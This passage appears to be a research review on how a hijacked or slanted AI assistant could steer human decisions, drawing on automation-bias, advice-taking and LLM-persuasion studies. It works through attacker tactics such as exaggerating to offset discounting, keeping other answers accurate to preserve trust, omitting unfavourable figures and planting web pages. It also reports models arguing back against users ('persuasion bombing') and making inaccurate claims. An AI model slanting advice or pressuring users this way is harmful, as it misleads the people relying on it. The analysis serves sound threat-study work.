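Large reviews suggest that the task explains much of the disagreement. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) compared preferences for AI and for humans in more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the subject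 and with the name researchers gave the AI. Comparing two suppliers' prices and repair times is much more like forecasting sales than judging a matter of personal taste, so the manager probably leans toward preferring AI.

The wording of advice also affects how people rate it. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults the same financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. Readers rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures even without a label, and they rated the AI-style text higher for quality when it carried a planner's label. An attacker who can rewrite a system prompt could ask for the planner's style too, though the study measured what people said they would rely on and observed no decisions.

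Aversion to AI advice only partly protects people from a hijacked assistant. A manager who gives all AI advice half as much weight halves the effect of any slant, but she still errs in the attacker's direction and loses half the benefit of the good advice. Most reasons for discounting AI advice are unrelated to whether it is slanted. Visible mistakes would put her off, but a slanted assistant can avoid them by being right about everything except which of two close offers is better.

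### A known bias and a hidden one

If the manager knew that the assistant always understated A's reliability by 20 points, she could add the 20 points back. Economists have modelled this kind of correction. In cheap-talk models, which go back to Crawford and Sobel (1982), an informed adviser with its own interests sends messages that don't themselves affect anyone's payoff or commit the adviser to anything. The listener knows those interests and interprets each message by working out when such an adviser would send it. The adviser can't systematically fool her, though its messages become vaguer as their interests diverge. In Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the adviser commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the listener knows the rule. The adviser can still gain by choosing a convenient rule, such as a test that weak products often pass, but the listener's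 beliefs are right on average.

In both models, the listener knows what the adviser wants or how it selects its evidence. A hijacker takes that knowledge away. The manager can't correct the assistant's estimate by adding 20 points if she doesn't know the size or direction of its error.

Liu and Sinchaisri's model comes closer to this case. The listener treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise measurement and averages it with her own view, while the adviser knows that she does this and aims for a target. With only one adviser, write m for her own estimate, w for the weight she gives the advice and r for the target. The adviser's best recommendation is then

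$$S = r + \frac{1-w}{w}\,(r - m)$$

If someone starts at 100 and gives the advice a weight of 0.37, an attacker who wants them at 90 would have the assistant recommend roughly 73. So a pass-through of 37% does not cap the damage, because an attacker can exaggerate to make up for the part that people ignore. There must be limits to this, since 73 is more likely to look wrong than 90. Choi and colleagues tested only two plausible portfolios, so nobody knows whether the 37% would hold for extreme advice. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser who is penalized for straying from a reference value, and that adviser exaggerates less.

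Consulting a second assistant dilutes the slant of the first. When participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment saw advice from both the city's AI and a personal AI, they put a weight of 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own estimate. But an attacker can often predict the second assistant's answer by asking it, then adjust the slant to offset it. If half of the users consult the second assistant, the model and these weights imply that the attacker misses the target by only about 16% of the gap between that target and the second assistant's answer. The experiment also tested a simple offset, in which the city's AI leaned the opposite way to cancel the personal AI's error. Final forecasts were somewhat closer to the truth, but the difference was not statistically significant, so real people are harder to steer than the model suggests.

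Many people don't get the second opinion if it takes effort. In some rounds of the same experiment, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it.

People may be able to learn about the bias from experience if they get feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who received feedback learned to calibrate their trust in the model's claims. The claims mostly answered scientific and reasoning questions, where answers can be checked. The manager gets almost no feedback, because she buys one set of pumps and never sees how the others would have performed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people no feedback on an opaque AI's recommendations, and found signs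 that they don't treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, which they would have to do to correct for the bias. According to Choi and colleagues, earlier work by Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly found that the weight people gave an algorithm's forecasts barely depended on how informative the algorithm was compared with their own knowledge.

### From a lower estimate to a lost vote

Many decisions are yes or no, and how much a slant in the advice matters then depends on how close the case is. In the following example, every number except the 37% is invented.

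A firm will replace its old pumps if the expected saving is at least £100,000 a year. After honest advice, the managers' estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 (in thousands), so each manager has a 50% chance of approving. An attacker then lowers the assistant's estimate by 20. With a pass-through of 37%, the managers' average falls by 7.4, to 92.6. The chance that one of them still approves is

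$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{92.6 - 100}{20}\right) = \Phi(-0.37) \approx 0.36$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Now suppose that nine managers vote, all of them use the same assistant, and their remaining errors are independent. The chance that at least five approve is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}P^k(1-P)^{9-k} \approx 0.18$$

The table repeats the calculation for projects with a stronger case.

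| Mean estimate after honest advice | One manager approves: honest advice | Slanted advice | Majority of nine approves: honest advice | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| 110 | 69% | 55% | 89% | 63% |
| 130 | 93% | 87% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

A majority vote makes the slant more damaging when the case is close and nearly harmless when the case is strong. Voting tends to cancel out errors that differ from person to person, so the error the voters share decides the outcome. If only one of the nine managers used the slanted assistant, approval of the close project would fall from 50% to 46%.

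The 18% depends on the independence assumption. Managers who work in the same office and read the same reports will share other errors too. If they shared all of them, the nine managers would all vote the same way and the chance of approval would be 36%, so the chance for a real committee would be somewhere in between. The calculation also leaves out discussion, in which one sceptic might persuade the others.

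Helmer and colleagues found that people respond to advice in different ways, but this makes only a small difference here. Suppose that 37% of managers move by the full 20 and the rest ignore the assistant. Individual approval then falls to 37% instead of 36% for the close project, and to 84% instead of 87% for the strongest project. The strongest project loses more support because a few people who follow the assistant all the way lower approval of a good proposal more than many people who each move a little.

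### Many people, one model

The committee is a small case of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that this can leave everyone worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than each alternative they had, because its errors affect all of them at once (*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the result). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes later work by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how often systems with shared components reject the same individuals. A job applicant misjudged by one employer's software can normally try another employer, but that doesn't help if the other employer uses the same software.

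Switching to a different company's model may not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, especially larger models and models from the same company. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

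The 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Every model's error on a question uses the same outcome, so part of the correlation comes from the measure. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with humans is fair only if the human figures use the same kind of question and the same measure.

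Spiro also looked for the models' influence on people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts then moved towards the models' answers. They did, but no more than one would expect from everyone learning what was going to happen. After accounting for that, the forecasts moved 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. That is far below the 37% of the pension experiment, and there are good reasons for the gap:

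- The later forecasts date from February 2023 or soon after, when few forecasters can have been using ChatGPT routinely.
- The models' answers came from GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which didn't exist yet. The test therefore assumes that the original ChatGPT leaned the same way.
- Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow them.
- The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

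It is therefore weak evidence that shared models don't affect people's judgement. The evidence that they do is also patchy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group more alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites field evidence that people's decisions in cryptocurrency markets converged after they gained access to generative AI, but also a bargaining study in which AI did not make outcomes more uniform. None of this work involved an attacker.

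For hijacking, shared errors between companies matter less than which part of the system the attacker has reached. If someone slants one firm's system prompt or one copy of the weights, assistants elsewhere are unaffected, and a manager who asks one of them gets a second opinion free of the attacker's influence, though it may have other flaws. A planted web page, however, can reach every assistant that retrieves it. Gemini, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT all repeated Germain's hot-dog story, and a user who consulted all three would have counted one blog post as three sources. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that errors cancel only when opinions are independent, and that people tend to give in to a majority, so three matching answers could do more harm than one.

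Market responses can also limit the effect of a shared slant. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated freight markets in which language models chose the carriers, and prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices. On the first day the models crowded onto the same carriers, as the theory predicts. Whether the crowding lasted depended more on the market's rules than on the models. If hundreds of firms followed a slanted assistant to supplier B, B's delivery times would grow, its prices would probably rise, and some buyers would go back to A. This correction doesn't happen when a government approves a single dam or drug on slanted advice.

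## Automation bias and the acceptance of wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have recently run similar experiments with doctors and other people who use language models. In most of these experiments, the advice was plainly wrong and participants had some way of finding that out, whereas an adviser's slant toward one of two similar offers is harder to notice.

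*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when the purchasing manager rejects supplier A because the assistant falsely claims that A has no repair service. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the assistant's summary leaves out that B's warranty excludes the pump seals and the manager never notices.

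### The cockpit experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who developed the idea of automation bias, wanted to know whether computers meant to prevent pilots' mistakes could cause new ones. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students carry out a simple simulated flight. All of them had accurate gauges, and half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and signaled when to act. The computer was usually right, but it failed to report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

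Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of the events that it missed, while students who had it responded correctly to 59%. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

Professional pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine fire warning that the other instruments didn't support. Nearly all shut down the engine. Afterwards, many remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. If people misremember evidence in this way after taking advice from chatbots, a manager might sincerely report that she found independent evidence for choosing B.

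The percentages are dated, and they come from students who were new to the task and used simple warning systems. The comparison with a group that had no computer is still useful because it shows that the aid itself caused the missed events.

### Why people stop checking

Researchers have proposed four main causes of automation bias: saved effort, trust learned from past accuracy, shared responsibility and time pressure. These causes overlap, but experiments can partly separate them.

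Saving effort doesn't fully explain why people follow bad advice. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people opened before acting on an automated diagnosis. Some of those who accepted a false diagnosis had skipped the readings that would have exposed it, but others had opened all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, therefore describes the problem as one of attention. A person can look at a contradictory reading without thinking about what it means.

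People check a machine less once its past accuracy has led them to trust it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. They missed many more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This difference largely disappeared when monitoring was their only task, which also fits the attention explanation. The effect of past accuracy gives an attacker one more reason to leave the assistant's other answers unaltered.

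The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces these errors. In a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The same kind of instruction made no significant difference to the airline pilots, although pilots who already felt personally accountable checked more. Two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone, which suggests that requiring a second signature may not protect a firm from wrong advice.

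Recent studies with AI give little support to the popular explanation that time pressure makes people accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, with advice from an AI tool that was not described as a language model. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share exceeded 25%. This rate was about the same with and without a time limit, though the errors seemed to be larger under pressure. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. In another 29 assessments, the advice corrected a mistake.

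### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

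Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Its errors couldn't have misled the others, so the loss among those who consulted it was probably larger.

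These results also allow a rough estimate of pass-through. The adjusted gap between the groups' scores for first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. If copying the advice earned full marks when it was correct and nothing on the three flawed cases, a doctor who copied everything would have scored 100% in one group and 50% in the other, and the pass-through would be 18.3/50, or 37%. That matches the pension experiment, but partly by luck, because the estimate depends on how the flawed advice was scored. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks. If all the planted errors were of that kind, copying them would have lowered the score by only 25 points, and the pass-through would be 73%.

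The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. This hardly matters for hijacking, because the relevant comparison is with an honest assistant. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the errors, only that it didn't prevent them.

People are more likely to accept wrong advice when it comes with a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time if none of its citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. When the model was right, citations raised the share of doctors who corrected their own mistake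 from 34% to 77%.

The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have judged its sources generously, so the true effect of a citation could be smaller. The result is still worrying for assistants that search the web, because a page planted by supplier B can change the answer and then appear under it as a citation.

An older study is closer to hijacking in one respect, because the AI's errors followed a pattern. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians AI predictions about why patients had trouble breathing. Some of the models were systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. These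 were image models, so the study provides little evidence of how persuasive a chatbot's explanation would be. But each clinician saw only a few cases, which would have made a pattern hard to spot.

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

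Some participants worked alone, while others had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers in the two experiments that best allow a comparison.

| | No AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
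|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3 (450 people), no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figures for right and wrong AI answers include questions where the participant never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it for about 54% of questions, before they could know whether the answer would be wrong, so nearly all of the 39.5-point gap between right and wrong advice must come from those questions. Dividing 39.5 by 0.54 suggests that the content of the advice changed people's accuracy by about 73 points when they asked for it. This is about twice the pass-through in the pension experiment. One likely reason is that these participants, unlike the pension savers, could consult the AI before thinking about the question themselves.

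Shaw and Nave instead emphasise that participants who opened the chat followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of the advice. The planted answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong, so many participants would have given a wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it means that wrong advice reduced correct answers by just under a third.

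Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence didn't fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers from it. So a manager's confidence in her choice is weak evidence that the assistant advised her well.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse overall, but when they opened the chat they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). Shaw and Nave later combined all three experiments and found more surrender under time pressure, though the effect barely reached the usual level of significance. That analysis compares following the wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle, and a person with 30 seconds may reject the answer but run out of time to find the right one. The rates of following wrong advice are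 a more direct comparison, and they give little reason to think the deadline made people more gullible.

Rewards and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without the reward and feedback. But they also did better when the advice was right, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice only fell from 37.8 to 35.5 points. An attacker who controlled the chatbot would therefore have had nearly as much influence over their accuracy. Participants received the reward and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. If most of the improvement came from the feedback, it probably wouldn't carry over to the purchasing manager, who gets almost none.

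### When the user pushes back

Even when a manager questions the assistant, it may argue back. Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues studied this among 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a language model on a business problem. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that when consultants challenged the model's analysis, it added arguments and appealed more strongly to its own credibility and to the user's emotions instead of reconsidering. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model also flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for.

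Lifshitz told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to the practice of having a person check the model's work. This claim goes further than the evidence in these accounts. They document the model's tactics, and MIT Sloan Management Review writes only that the tactics could convince users to override their own judgement. Measuring how often this happens would require an experiment that compares consultants facing a model that argues back with consultants facing one that doesn't, and counts the wrong recommendations in each group.

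The study also seems to conflict with the donation experiment, in which the chatbot never challenged a user's plan outright. The situations differ, since the donors had their own plans for their winnings, whereas the consultants were disputing an analysis the model had written. Different models probably behave differently too. In the pump example, the assistant may go along with the manager if she mentions early on that she likes A. If she waits for its recommendation and then objects, it may defend B with a page of new reasons, which would be hard to assess without an engineer to consult.

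### Officials and soldiers

The studies closest to government decisions are older and involve no chatbots. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers after seeing a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence about each teacher. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

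In all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, but they define it differently from the cockpit researchers. Mosier and Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and asked whether the aid caused errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. People could well follow bad advice too often from both sources, and that would be enough for a hijacker.

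The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits existing beliefs. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment can't rule out that civil servants were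 less prone to selective adherence all along. The evidence for selective adherence in this work comes from the general public, so it doesn't show that officials follow algorithms selectively.

If officials show selective adherence, mostly accepting advice that suits them, a slanted assistant would have trouble turning a supporter of a dam into an opponent. It could still give officials who were leaning towards the dam an apparently neutral reason to approve it, which may be enough to sway a divided committee. But the experiments concerned ethnic stereotypes, and their findings may not apply to opinions about dams.

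*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after seeing advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and the description of the AI also affected how much they relied on the advice.

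These participants were members of the public, not officers or analysts, and identifying an aircraft is a much narrower task than deciding whether to respond to one. It is reasonable to guess from the study that staff who have just started using AI and like it might be most at risk, but the study doesn't measure how often a ministry would accept a wrong assessment.

### Whether relying on a good adviser is a bias

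Some of this behaviour is sensible. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the manager is right 70% of the time, and she can't tell which answers are wrong, she does best by always following its advice, even though she will then make an error of commission in 10% of cases. Shaw and Nave similarly write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" where the system is statistically better than the person.

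The chatbot was designed to be wrong on about half of the questions, yet participants who had access to it in the first experiment got about 51% right on average, compared with 45.8% for those without it. People who are wrong more than half the time can gain from an adviser that is right only about half the time. The doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* also improved overall, even though they accepted some wrong answers.

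A fairer test is whether people check when checking is worth the cost. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on wrong advice and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

$$e \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake costs £20,000, and that a check takes £100 of the manager's time and catches half of all errors. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of £200, so she should do it. If a better model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of £50, so she should skip it. By this standard the students in the flight simulator were biased, because glancing at the gauges took almost no effort.

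This reasoning fails under attack because the manager estimates e from experience. An attacker can raise the error rate on pumps to 50% and leave it unchanged on everything else, and she will still estimate it at 0.5%. Better models could therefore make hijacking more effective, since they give users good reasons to stop checking. The problem is worse when the two offers are nearly equal. Choosing the wrong one then costs the buyer little, so even a manager who suspected a slant might not investigate, although Supplier B gains the whole contract.

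### What expertise changes

Experts can also be misled, though it should be harder because they have more accurate opinions of their own and know where to look for errors. The pilots shut down a working engine, and the doctors in Pakistan lost 14 points even though the trial registration describes the planted errors as subtle but meant to be identifiable by trained physicians.

The pathologists look much more resistant, with a rate of only 7%, but the studies count errors differently. The pathologists gave their own estimate before seeing the advice, and an error counted only if they reversed a correct judgement. The doctors in Pakistan could read the recommendation before forming any view. We can't tell from these figures whether pathologists are more careful or whether giving an answer first protects people.

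Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, the chatbot's errors had less effect on people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard, and more effect on people who trusted AI more. These correlations don't show that lowering someone's trust would protect them, and people with low trust also lose the benefit of good advice.

Knowledge of the subject probably protects people better against false claims than against a skewed weighting of criteria. An engineer who has maintained both makes of pump would notice a false claim about A's repair service. She would be less likely to notice that the assistant has given repair speed twice as much weight as price, because reasonable engineers disagree about how much each should count.

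### From wrong answers to slanted ones

The experiments planted errors on questions that have a right answer, but hijacking often concerns questions without one, such as whether a city should build a tram or which of two good pumps to buy. Accuracy can't show how far an official has been misled on these questions. Pass-through can still be measured, because it doesn't require a right answer.

A slant on a question with no right answer could be more or less effective than a planted error. It could be more effective because the manager can't check "B is the safer choice" the way she can work out the price of the ball. It could be less effective on political questions, because people often already hold views on them and may discount an assistant that disagrees. People have no such views about bat-and-ball puzzles, so the experiments are a better guide to technical choices on which the person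 has no strong opinion, such as the pumps, than to contested policies.

The planted errors were also far more frequent than an attacker would need. Half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong, as were three of the six recommendations in Pakistan. This gave participants more chance to learn to distrust the assistant than a careful attacker would, so in this respect the experiments probably underestimate the danger. However, Shaw and Nave's wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting. A slant that goes against the manager's first impression would meet more resistance, so their results may overestimate the danger in that case.

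The largest gap in this evidence concerns omissions. Shaw and Nave planted only wrong answers, which users could see and question. If an assistant slants its advice by leaving out B's worst repair figures, the manager sees nothing to question. The students in the flight simulator missed 41% of the events that their computer failed to report, although the gauges were in front of them. To notice the missing figures, the manager would have to check the original offer, which may run to 60 pages and which she gave to the assistant to avoid reading it.

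## How persuasive model-written arguments are

A manager who questions the assistant's advice may end up in an argument with it, and current models argue well. When researchers instruct a model to persuade people of a position, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves their agreement by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The model in these experiments argued for one side throughout, which a slanted adviser wouldn't normally do. The experiments therefore show how strongly a hijacked assistant could defend its stance if challenged, but they don't measure how far an ordinary slanted answer would move the manager.

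### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. They involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side, then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points several changes added to the effect.

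| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| An instruction to present facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

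The training done after a model's main training run affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Picking the best of several drafts raised a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The Llama model is in the same size range as the ones Yan and colleagues attacked with bit flips, so a small model run by a firm could be persuasive enough to matter.

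Personalisation added very little to persuasiveness, even though the models had the participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions their age, income or party. Every model could still adapt to what the person wrote during the conversation, so the result shows only that personal data adds little beyond this adaptation. An attacker who wants to favour supplier B can therefore slant the advice the same way for every buyer without knowing anything about them.

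The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims in the conversation. Across the eight styles of argument the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as trained canvassers do, persuaded people less than simply telling it to be persuasive.

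The extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

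### Voters, quiz takers and debaters

Opinions about candidates in a national election should be harder to change than opinions on an obscure policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The three samples totaled more than 5,800 people, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, and another 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

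Lin and colleagues note in their abstract that the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements usually do. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because an advertisement lasts perhaps half a minute and reaches people who would rather skip it, while these participants had agreed to take part in a study and wrote replies.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who had a financial reason to try hard. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Their chat partner, either the model or a paid human, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

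People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. With Claude as a partner, they got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human partners, they got 78.0% and 62.4%. Since the advice was either right or wrong, the gap between Claude's two figures gives a pass-through of 27%, or 34% by the paper's separate measure of how often people chose the answer their partner argued for. This pass-through is lower than in the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, perhaps because the quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

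The advantage over humans was also smaller for DeepSeek v3, which did significantly better than people only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison used human persuaders from the earlier experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely, with models more persuasive than people in some studies and less persuasive in others, and that much of the variation comes from context.

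*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. In three of its four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text chat without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

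| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | Extra shift with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by one point, which could be due to chance. The last row compares the coached debaters with only the AI conversations from that experiment. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

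But the debaters train for speaking, and here they had to type. Their average reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, which is far slower than speech. The models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Debaters might do much better by telephone, but a buyer who consults a chatbot is normally reading text.

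### Why more claims persuade

The limit on length and speed also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well the models understood them also fell, but only by about half as much. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

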